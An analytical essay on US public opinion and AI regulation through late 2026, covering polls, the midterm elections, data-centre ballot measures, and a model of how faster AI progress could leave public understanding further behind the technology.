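These polls may mostly show that people like the sound of safeguards. In September's Quinnipiac University Poll, 91% thought it was important for the country to establish guardrails for AI. But "guardrails" are good almost by definition, and the question didn't mention any drawbacks.

However, people do reject some restrictions. *NEW POLL* (Jain, 2026) reports that voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries, with software engineering and manufacturing as the exceptions. Most people still support safeguards when the question includes a tradeoff. Of the Quinnipiac respondents, 86% wanted independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development, and 77% chose stopping or slowing down when offered four options. In *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2025), eight in ten voters preferred developing AI carefully over developing it rapidly to stay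 ahead of countries like China.

Still, respondents may see slower development as a problem for AI companies rather than for themselves. A better test would name something people want. In the Navigator poll, half of respondents picked health and science as one of the two things about AI that made them most hopeful, so support might fall if respondents were told that regulation would delay new medical treatments.

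Gun control shows how far support can fall in a real campaign. In 2016, national polls regularly found that more than eight in ten Americans favoured background checks for all gun buyers. That November, only 48% of voters in Maine supported a measure to extend the checks to private sales, and a similar one in Nevada passed by less than a percentage point. Many people own guns in both states, which explains part of the gap. But opponents also had months to explain what the measures would require, and their supporters cared intensely. If AI safety standards lost as much support as background checks did in Maine, support would fall from 86% to about 50%.

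### How AI ranks against other issues

The advance of computers or technology never got more than 1% of mentions in Gallup's unprompted question between March and September 2026, and got less than half a percent in four of those seven months. In September, 30% named the government or poor leadership and 13% the cost of living. People could name more than one problem, so they could have mentioned AI as well as their main complaint.

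AI could still matter politically. Abortion and the environment also got 1% each in September, and guns got less than half a percent, yet all three have influenced elections. The question also can't reliably detect early growth in salience, because in polls of about 1,000 people, a doubling from 1% to 2% would be within the margin of error.

People show more interest in AI when poll questions offer a list of issues, and that interest has grown somewhat. Jain reports that 6% of voters in June put AI among their top two issues. Navigator asks people to choose the top five issues for the president and Congress.

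| Navigator survey | AI among top five issues |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | 7% |
| August 2026 | 11% |
| September 2026 | 16% |
| October 2026 | 21% |

AI grew more than any other issue on the list during the year. By October, it was level with crime and taxes but still far behind inflation and the cost of living (61%).

AI's share grew by half a point a month until August and then by five points a month. Between August and September, the Reuters/Ipsos poll found no clear change in how harmful people thought AI was, and Quinnipiac's September result was close to its March result. AI can apparently rise quickly on people's list of priorities while concern about it stays level. The warnings of September 2026 may have caused this rise, but election advertising could also have done so, because candidates were talking about data centres at the same time.

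### Two theories of how opinion reaches policy

Low salience matters because politicians can safely ignore a majority that won't base its votes on the issue. In *The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy* (2003), the sociologist Paul Burstein reviewed three decades of research and found that opinion affected policy in about three quarters of the cases researchers had tested, with a stronger effect on more salient issues. He later argued that such estimates are too high, since researchers tend to study issues the public already cares about.

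A simple calculation shows why salience makes a difference:

votes at stake = share who hold the opinion × chance that they vote on it

Suppose that 86% of voters favour AI safety standards and 9% oppose them, as in the Quinnipiac poll. If 1% of the supporters would change their vote over the issue, a politician who blocks the standards loses about 0.9% of all votes. If 20% of the opponents would change theirs, a politician who backs the standards loses 1.8%. The politician does better by siding with the 9%, even before counting donations. But if 5% of the supporters would change their vote, a politician who blocks the standards would lose 4.3%.

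Politicians also have to know what voters want. For *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2019) asked senior congressional staff to estimate opinion in their own districts or states on five policies, including background checks and limits on carbon emissions. Many were far off, especially those who relied on conservative and business groups for information. Opinion on AI could be even harder for them to judge because so few voters bring it up unprompted.

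The political scientist Christopher Wlezien (1995) studied what happens after the government acts. In *The Public as Thermostat*, he argued that people compare the policy they have with the policy they want, much as a thermostat compares a room's temperature with its setting. For AI regulation, this would mean

demand for more regulation = regulation people want − regulation they have

Wlezien tested the idea on American government spending and found that when defence spending went up, support for further increases went down. Support could fall even if people's ideal level of defence spending stayed the same, because actual spending had moved closer to it.

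If the public wants AI regulation at 6 on a strictness scale from 0 to 10 and currently has it at 2, demand for more regulation is the difference, 4. A law that raised regulation to 5 would reduce demand to 1, even though people were no less worried about AI. If more powerful systems then made people want regulation at 8, demand would rise to 3.

The theory only works if people notice what the government has done. Most voters will never read an AI law, so a weak one with an impressive name could reduce demand for oversight about as much as a strong one.

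### What voters said in November 2026

The midterm elections of November 2026 were the first good opportunity to measure political demand for AI oversight. Democrats won control of both houses of Congress. Surveys of voters differed widely on how much AI affected the result.

In post-election research by Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, AI came last among the factors that drove people's votes, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). In an October NBC poll, 3% named AI data centres as the country's most important issue (Reason, 2026, *It was a data center election after all*). Yet in the NBC exit poll, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote (Gage, 2026, *The AI Factions*).

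Most of the difference probably comes from what each poll asked. A voter can call ten issues major factors but can name only one as the most important. The exit poll also asked about AI and data centres together, so someone angry about an electricity bill could answer yes without having any opinion about AI itself. In another poll, the same voter might have named the cost of living as the main issue. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters named the economy as the top issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy.

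Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concludes that AI didn't decide people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victories partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. Hashim's conclusion fits the surveys better. The president was unpopular on many subjects and voters were worried about prices, so the Democrats could have won without AI as an issue.

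Few people had voted because of AI, but voters still expected the winners to act on it in the new Congress. When Cygnal asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on, respondents placed AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

### Races in which AI groups spent money

Super PACs, campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited amounts, put $72.3 million into election races because of AI. Gage attributes $27.9 million of this to the industry's side and $44.4 million to groups that want tighter control of the technology or the companies.

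Two networks backed candidates from both parties, so their results help separate the effect of AI from the effect of party. Leading the Future, funded largely by the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and by OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, wants one light federal law to override state laws. The Public First network (a different organisation from the London polling firm) wants binding safety rules, and its biggest funder is Anthropic. The table shows the results Gage lists, except those for Leading the Future's candidates in safe seats.

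| Network | Democrats it backed | Republicans it backed |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 1 of 1 won | 0 of 3 won |
| Public First | 4 of 4 won | 1 of 5 won |

A candidate's party predicts these results far better than their position on AI does. In one Florida district, the Democrat backed by Leading the Future beat the Republican backed by Public First. If voters had been choosing based on AI safety, Public First's Republicans should have done better. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) also reports that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost.

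Two other groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, campaigned against candidates they considered too friendly to the AI industry. All ten candidates they targeted lost (the groups' combined count is 11 because both targeted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio). Nine of the ten were Republicans, and their losses could be due to a national swing in which Democrats took more than 40 House seats from Republicans. The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles. The swing can't explain his loss, but one race isn't enough to show that AI was the cause.

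A similar problem affects Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026), which had rated every member of Congress from AI sceptic to AI booster. It found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by the day after the election were boosters. We would also need to know what share of the surviving House Republicans were boosters. If that was also about 87%, boosters were no more likely to lose than other Republicans.

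Campaign advertising is also weak evidence that AI won votes. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a Semafor article on an analysis that found Democrats in more than 130 races had run advertisements against technology companies or data centres. Reason notes that Democrats who featured data centres tended to do worse than those who didn't, and suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centres, leaving Democrats with little to attack. Another possible explanation is that Democrats in difficult races were more willing to try the subject.

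South Carolina is the most plausible exception. Annie Andrews, a Democrat, defeated Senator Darline Graham, whom Andrews's advertisements called "Data Center Darline". Leading the Future had spent $3.2 million on Graham according to official records, or $4.8 million according to press reports. But even there, the argument was mainly about prices and loyalty to an unpopular president. Newsweek describes advertisements that accused Graham of caring more about the president's data centre than about the cost of living.

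### Votes on data centres

Data centres did much worse than the AI industry's candidates. Voters in ten states considered 41 local measures, and the side opposed to development won 40 of them. Mills reports that voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped companies build. In the only defeat for opponents, voters in Harwood, North Dakota, turned down a requirement to review data centres and other developments. (Reason counts two defeats.)

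These are real votes, so they are better evidence of demand than a poll, but they aren't a representative sample of the country. Some of the measures were responses to particular projects. Towns with nothing planned rarely hold such votes, and they might have been less hostile.

National polls suggest that the difference wouldn't be very large. Seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own community in a May Gallup survey cited by Newsweek, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that big majorities of midterm voters opposed having one. Mills quotes the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily as saying that Democrats and Republicans didn't vote very differently in places that restricted data centres.

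Opposition to data centres grew quickly. Reason, which is sympathetic to the industry, says data centres were practically a non-issue as recently as 2025. Politicians also responded quickly. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, both became more sceptical of them as the election approached. Andrew Mamo, an adviser to Democratic campaigns, took this as a sign of public pressure, although he hadn't seen either governor's private polling.

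Most residents give up little by opposing a data centre. In Cygnal's focus groups, people described the buildings as soulless places where nobody works, and some asked why the country needed more of them when Netflix and satellite navigation already worked. The companies would pay for the building, and the people who use the AI could be anywhere. Voters might be less decisive about a measure that took away their chatbot.

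### How the theories fare

The contrast between data centres and frontier AI (the most capable systems) fits Burstein's finding. Large majorities have supported AI safeguards for years, but Congress has passed no comprehensive law on the safety of frontier systems. Where people cared enough about data centres to organise, they got restrictions within about a year. The ballot measures don't show whether politicians respond to salient opinion, because voters decided them directly. Abbott's and Shapiro's changes of position are more relevant, but they are only two cases.

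Another explanation is that data centres are easier to regulate. A town can refuse a planning application, but only a government with technical staff can decide whether a new model is safe. If that is the main reason for the contrast, greater salience alone won't produce a good law on frontier AI.

The thermostatic model of public opinion is harder to test so far. Support for more regulation rose between December 2025 and October 2026, while the president argued against slowing AI down. The model predicts such a rise when people get less regulation than they want. But the rise was small, and people could have wanted more regulation because AI had become more capable. The model's more distinctive prediction is that demand will fall after the government acts, but the government hasn't yet acted on a large scale.

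The new Congress may provide a test. Hashim expects it to pass a law in early 2027 with tough safety standards, compulsory testing and government approval for the most powerful models. If it does, and Navigator repeats its question, the theory predicts that fewer than 66% will want more regulation, even if people are as worried about AI as before. Pollsters could look for the same effect in towns that have restricted data centres, where support for further limits should fall compared with similar towns that haven't voted.

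### Do local costs help or hinder laws on catastrophic risk?

Anger about electricity bills could bring allies to people who fear a catastrophe from AI. Local and national causes can reinforce each other, as fights over particular nuclear sites did before Germany's exit from nuclear power. But a voter who wants a cheaper bill isn't necessarily asking for safety tests on AI models.

People who oppose data centres mostly give local reasons. Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026) reports that 65% of adults in a March Quinnipiac poll opposed one in their community. Many cited electricity costs (72%) and water use (64%). Congress or a state could address both by making companies pay for their own power and water, but that wouldn't make any AI system safer.

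Opponents of data centres may also have reasons they don't state. Persily thinks broader anxiety about AI affects how people see data centres, and some people in Cygnal's focus groups wondered whether the centres would be used for surveillance. Mamo found that voters were angry more about a world changing too fast for them to control than about any one thing. If so, some opponents are using the only vote they have on AI to express wider unease, and they may support national rules as well.

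Navigator's results give some support to this view. When people chose their top two concerns about AI, 44% picked safety and security, compared with 35% for the economy and 35% for society. But the safety and security category covered cyberattacks, scams and dangerous weapons as well as AI threatening humanity, so it's impossible to tell how many people were thinking of extinction.

The election helped the cause of frontier regulation more directly. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia campaigned on hard-line positions against data centres. In Congress, Hashim argues, the Democrats' large majorities reduce their need to compromise, and members of both parties have less reason to fear the AI industry's money. Voters chose Democrats mostly for reasons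 other than extinction risk or data centres, but the Democrats also want AI legislation.

Local anger over data centres could hinder AI oversight by dividing lawmakers who otherwise agree. On Newsweek's scale from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster), the average Republican in Congress scored 3.64 on data centres and the average Democrat 1.97. The parties were close on safety, regulation, jobs and national security. A bill that combined limits on data centres with safety tests for frontier models could therefore lose Republicans who would have supported the tests alone, and it would need some Republican votes, and probably the president's signature, to pass.

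Data centres could also become a more partisan subject than AI safety. *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026) reports that a Hart Research exit poll for Climate Power, a campaign group, gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among battleground voters. In AP-NORC's September poll of all adults, the parties were almost level on who would handle AI better. The samples and questions are too different for a precise comparison, and Climate Power has an obvious interest in the result. But if Democrats believe it, they have a good reason to keep campaigning on data centres rather than on an issue that is harder to explain.

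The other danger is that restrictions on data centres satisfy the demand for AI regulation. Voters who see their state block a large project may feel that the government has dealt with AI, and the thermostat theory predicts that they will then ask for less regulation. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) summarises a warning from the journalist Casey Newton that regulating AI isn't as simple as banning data centres, since companies can build them in other states or countries. Newton also points to social media, which Congress debated for years after 2016 without passing meaningful regulation.

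Data-centre bans could still affect catastrophic risk by accident. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoriums could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data-centre capacity. Less computing power might slow the development of dangerous systems and give governments more time. But the bans could also just move the work abroad, where American safety laws would be harder to enforce.

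For now, local anger about data centres probably helps the push for AI oversight more than it hinders it, because it has made politicians pay attention and a majority in Congress is ready to write a law. That could change if Congress deals with electricity prices first and then loses interest. Researchers could test whether the anger carries over to AI safety by checking if members whose districts voted on data centres are more likely than colleagues from the same party to support safety tests for frontier models. If those members support only measures on power and water, it hasn't carried over.

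## If AI capabilities arrived sooner, would public understanding arrive sooner too?

Suppose AI companies achieve in one year what would otherwise have taken them two. An optimist could argue that the public would be just as well prepared, because people would also react a year earlier:

1. Opinion about AI responds to exposure.
2. Exposure follows public release.
3. Faster progress brings releases forward.
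4. So opinion comes forward by the same number of months as the technology.

If the optimist is right that public opinion depends on exposure to AI, it matters little for public readiness whether dangerous AI arrives in 2028 or 2032. If opinion depends on elapsed time instead, each year sooner that dangerous AI arrives leaves the public a year less to prepare. Polls mostly support the exposure view, but the other steps in the optimist's argument could still fail.

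### The case for letting people see AI early

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* made the best-known case for gradual release in 2023, a few months after the company released ChatGPT. It proposed releasing a series of increasingly powerful systems on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is generally smarter than humans. OpenAI argued that a gradual transition gives people and institutions "time to understand what's happening", to experience the benefits and drawbacks, and to put regulation in place.

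Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains AI on people's judgements of its answers. OpenAI used the method for ChatGPT. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano argued that if researchers had avoided RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer and faced a more abrupt change later. He attributed ChatGPT's impact to "a big mismatch between people's perceptions of LM [language model] abilities and reality".

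*My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (Barnett, 2023) comes closest to the first two steps of the argument. Barnett expects governments to adopt stricter safety rules as companies roll out more powerful systems. In 2023 the US issued an executive order on AI, Britain hosted a safety summit and Congress held hearings, although AI had barely affected the economy. Barnett thinks impressive language models, rather than campaigners, prompted most of this. But he also assumes that AI will improve noticeably over years, which leaves time to study each model's failures. A large enough speed-up would remove that time.

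None of the three argues that faster progress is harmless. OpenAI was defending the gradual release of its systems, and it wrote that slowing down might be necessary to give society enough time to adapt. Christiano, who was defending research on a training method, thought it reasonable to see the release of ChatGPT as destructive. Releasing a finished system early gives people more time with it, but they lose some of that time if the next one is built faster.

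The blogger Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* that a company that really wanted gradual change would release one system and wait for society to adapt before releasing another. OpenAI had instead helped Microsoft launch a second chatbot within three months of ChatGPT and was already preparing GPT-4.

### Does it help to tell people that AI is close?

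Public opinion changed when AI became more visible. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) found that between 2021 and 2023, Americans came to see AI as more threatening and to expect sentient AI sooner. This fits the exposure view, although, as with the Swiss survey, ChatGPT may not have caused the change.

Warnings that AI will arrive soon seem to have much less effect. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes an experiment that the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran with 2,440 American adults in March 2024. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses. The predicted year was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. A control group read no date.

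Taken together, the warnings made people modestly more worried about unemployment, but only the 2060 version had a significant effect by itself, perhaps because people found it more believable. None of the dates made much difference to support for policies such as retraining workers. So even if companies announced that their research was moving twice as fast, most people might not react until they saw the results in products, jobs or accidents.

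Disbelief could also delay the reaction. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) found that the Swedish public considered transformative AI unlikely, and suggested this could lead governments to spend too little on long-term safety. Only a quarter of the people contacted took part, so the result may not represent Sweden well.

### Models the public doesn't see

The public can't encounter new AI capabilities as soon as they arrive if companies use their best models internally for months before releasing them. OpenAI spent six months testing and refining GPT-4 before its release. In *The Hidden AI Frontier*, Delaney and Acharya (2025) write that in August 2025 OpenAI had a model that performed at gold-medal level on the world's most prestigious mathematics competition, but that the public would have to wait months for it. They expect the wait could grow, because a company whose AI speeds up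 research has good reason not to sell it to competitors.

*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that of 20 participants who clearly addressed whether companies would release models capable of AI research, half expected companies to keep them internal and only a fifth expected a public release. The sample is small, but the participants know the field well.

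People can still hear about a model they can't use. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page report on Claude Mythos Preview, which it had decided not to release broadly because the model was so good at hacking (*The Deferral Trap*). Selected technology companies got access first so that they could strengthen their defences. Delaney and Acharya call a period of limited access like this an "adaptation buffer". It can make institutions better prepared even while most people know the model only from headlines.

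Disclosure can be late and incomplete. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. It published this view on 5 November, nearly four months later. A companion report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

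*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that when companies use their best systems internally to develop new ones, decisions that outsiders can't examine determine the pace of public releases too. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) notes that the public learns what released systems can do at about the time of release, but it is unclear whether companies assess internal systems the same way.

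Faster progress will usually lead to earlier releases, since companies compete for customers. But if it also makes models more dangerous, they may spend longer in testing or reach the public in stages. Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati report in *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model* that the government asked for a staggered release of GPT-5.6 because of security concerns.

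OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2 in 2019, fearing that people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text. The company later called this "outsized caution", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, replied that the staged release was already an example of the gradual approach the company now favours.

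How much hidden models matter depends on where the danger comes from. Some researchers see AI as a "normal technology" whose benefits and risks come mainly from its use in the wider world. If they are right, slow adoption limits the danger however fast research goes, and people will encounter AI at about the same time as its risks. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project replies that the most aggressive users set the pace, and that AI companies can use new models in their own research almost immediately. The first view seems more convincing for job losses, which require employers to adopt AI, and the second for loss of control, because the most dangerous system could be one that its developer has never released.

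### How far behind would opinion be?

Even if companies released every AI system on the day they finished it, people would need time to react. A simple model can show how much this delay matters.

Let some AI milestone arrive after T months at normal speed, or after T/k months if progress runs k times as fast. Call the full change in opinion that the milestone warrants 100%. A share s of this change comes from exposure, which grows steadily as AI improves and takes L months to affect opinion. The remaining share follows the calendar and would finish after T months, whatever AI does. Cohort replacement is one such process. When the milestone arrives,

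opinion change so far = s × (1 − kL/T) + (1 − s) × 1/k

The first bracket is the share of progress towards the milestone that people have already reacted to. It can't be negative, so it counts as zero if kL is greater than T. The fraction 1/k is the share of the T months that has passed.

Suppose the milestone is 24 months away at normal speed and the reaction lag is 8 months. At normal speed, AI makes 8 months' worth of progress during that lag. At double speed, it makes 2 × 8 = 16 months' worth, or two thirds of the progress needed to reach the milestone. The table shows how much of the opinion change has happened by the time AI reaches the milestone.

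| Share of opinion change driven by exposure | Normal speed (month 24) | Double speed (month 12) |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 67% | 33% |
| Half of it | 83% | 42% |
| None of it | 100% | 50% |

(The bottom row starts at 100% only because the model assumes that calendar-driven change would have finished exactly on time.)

In the top row, opinion depends entirely on exposure, which is the best case for the optimist. People finish reacting to the milestone in month 32 at normal speed and month 20 at double speed, so opinion moves forward by 12 months, as the technology does. But at double speed, the public has made only a third of the adjustment it needs when the milestone arrives, compared with two thirds at normal speed.

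This happens because people's picture of AI is eight months out of date in both cases, and AI changes twice as much in eight months at double speed. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that since 2023, the length of the software tasks AI can complete half the time has doubled about every 131 days. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of about 3.6 over an eight-month lag, compared with about 13 at double speed.

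If only half the change in opinion comes from exposure, people finish reacting 8 months sooner, in month 24 instead of month 32. The shift is less than the full 12 months because the half tied to calendar dates can't finish any sooner.

The result is worse if companies delay releasing their models. Suppose a company reaches the milestone internally and releases each model six months after finishing it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. The total delay is then 14 months. If opinion depends entirely on exposure, then when the company reaches the milestone, opinion has made 42% of the change at normal speed and none at double speed.

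The eight-month lag is only an example. Concern about AI jumped in less than eight months in 2023, and support for nuclear power fell within weeks of the Three Mile Island accident. Understanding probably takes longer than concern because people have to learn something. Political demand also depends partly on dates that AI can't change.

Elections are the clearest example of something that wouldn't come sooner if AI progress sped up. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* gives March 2028 as the date by which AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of the company's research. That is about 15 months after December 2026 and 8 months before the next presidential election. If progress ran twice as fast from December 2026, the company would reach that point around July 2027, but the election would still be in November 2028. In between, AI would advance as much as it would in about 31 months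 at the normal rate, instead of 8. Congress can pass laws between elections, but its members have less reason to hurry while AI remains low on voters' lists of priorities.

### A one-off jump or a lasting speed-up

A single jump in progress does much less damage. Suppose AI leaps three months ahead early on and then returns to its normal speed, so the milestone arrives in month 21. People have had time to react to the leap by then, so exposure-driven opinion is again 8 months behind and has made 67% of the change, the same as without the leap. Calendar-driven opinion has three fewer months to change and reaches 88%. The public would be much less prepared if the leap came just before the milestone, when exposure-driven opinion would have made 54% of the change.

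An early release can speed up AI development and still give the public more warning overall. Christiano guessed that advanced AI would have arrived 1 to 4 weeks later if OpenAI hadn't released ChatGPT. A critic in the same discussion put the delay at 8 to 16 weeks. Christiano also thought that people would otherwise have discovered what language models could do when GPT-4 came out, about 15 weeks after ChatGPT. The public therefore gained 11 to 14 weeks of warning by his estimate, and somewhere between a gain of 7 weeks and a loss of 1 by the critic's. These are rough guesses, but they show why someone could support an early release and still oppose faster research.

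People can't always tell during a burst of progress whether it will last. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Mythos, suggests that the model's leap may have come partly from an unusually large amount of computing power. If so, later models could return to a slower pace.

There is stronger evidence of a lasting speed-up at Anthropic. METR estimated in November 2026 that the company's AI was improving about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other companies (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck to its continuing over the next year.

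The acceleration could also compound, because better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if it does, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In the lag model, once k reaches T/L (3 in the example), exposure doesn't change opinion at all before the milestone. The milestone then arrives after eight months, just as people begin to react to the first improvements.

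Public opinion showed no sign of speeding up during an earlier acceleration in AI capabilities. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores on its index of AI capabilities rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. Americans' concern about AI in daily life stayed level from 2023 to 2026, and the public fell further behind experts in its estimate of how important AI would become. This is only a rough check, because the question about concern doesn't measure what people know about AI, and much of the improvement was in programming and mathematics, where most people wouldn't notice it.

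### Could faster progress shorten the lag?

In the model, people take eight months to react no matter how dramatic the change is. This is the model's most doubtful assumption, and an optimist's best reply is that faster progress would also be harder to ignore.

People judge the weather against what they experienced in the past few years, so slow warming never feels very unusual. If they judge AI in a similar way, doubling the speed of change would double the difference they notice. Job losses could also be more noticeable if they happened faster. A firm that replaces a few departing employees with AI each year may attract little attention, but everyone in town would hear about it if the firm dismissed a third of its staff in one spring.

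Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* argues that the real political backlash against AI hasn't started yet. It cites a prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. If that happened in half the time, people would probably become alarmed in much less than eight months.

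To keep the public as well prepared as before, the lag has to shrink by the same factor as progress speeds up. At double speed, it would have to fall from 8 months to 4 for exposure-driven opinion to be 67% of the way when the milestone arrived, as it is at normal speed. If the lag fell to 2 months, opinion would be 83% of the way, and the public would be better prepared than before.

The COVID-19 pandemic shows that public understanding can lag events by only weeks, and that even this may be too slow. AI Futures Project recalls a column from 3 March 2020 in which the economist Tyler Cowen described two groups. One extrapolated the growth in infections, while the other trusted that the world seldom changes quickly and gave more weight to its own experience. Within weeks governments had closed schools and businesses, with broad public support. That was extraordinarily fast compared with the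 response to climate change. But if infections double every three days, a two-week delay multiplies them about 25 times.

Faster AI progress would also shorten the warning from a frightening AI accident. Alexander discusses the hope that such an accident would unite people against the danger, and observes that it would be much more useful five years before a dangerous superintelligence than five months before. If progress were twice as fast, an accident that would have given ten months' warning would give five, which is too little if people and governments take eight months to respond.

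The evidence on lags is mixed. The jump in 2023 suggests that opinion can move quickly when AI surprises people, but the prominent warnings of September 2026 had little measurable effect on concern within weeks. Faster progress would probably make the public understand AI sooner but leave it further behind the technology. The lag might halve whenever the pace of progress doubles, but nobody has yet observed this.

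| What to measure | Opinion is keeping pace if | Opinion is falling behind if |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion each month after a surprising release or accident | later reactions are faster than earlier ones, in proportion to the speed-up | people take as long to react as before |
| Public forecasts of what AI will do, compared with experts' forecasts and actual results | the gap stays the same or narrows while AI accelerates | the gap widens |
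| Time from a company's first internal use of a model to a public account of what it can do | the delay shrinks at least as fast as progress speeds up | the delay stays the same or grows |
| Opinion in occupations where AI spreads at different speeds | workers in the faster occupations react after less time | workers take equally long to react in both |

Annual surveys are too infrequent to measure how quickly the public reacts. If an AI system shocks the public in January and the next poll is in December, pollsters can't tell whether opinion took four months to change or eight. They would need to ask the same questions every month, starting before the shock, and include at least one about what AI can do alongside questions about how people feel about it.
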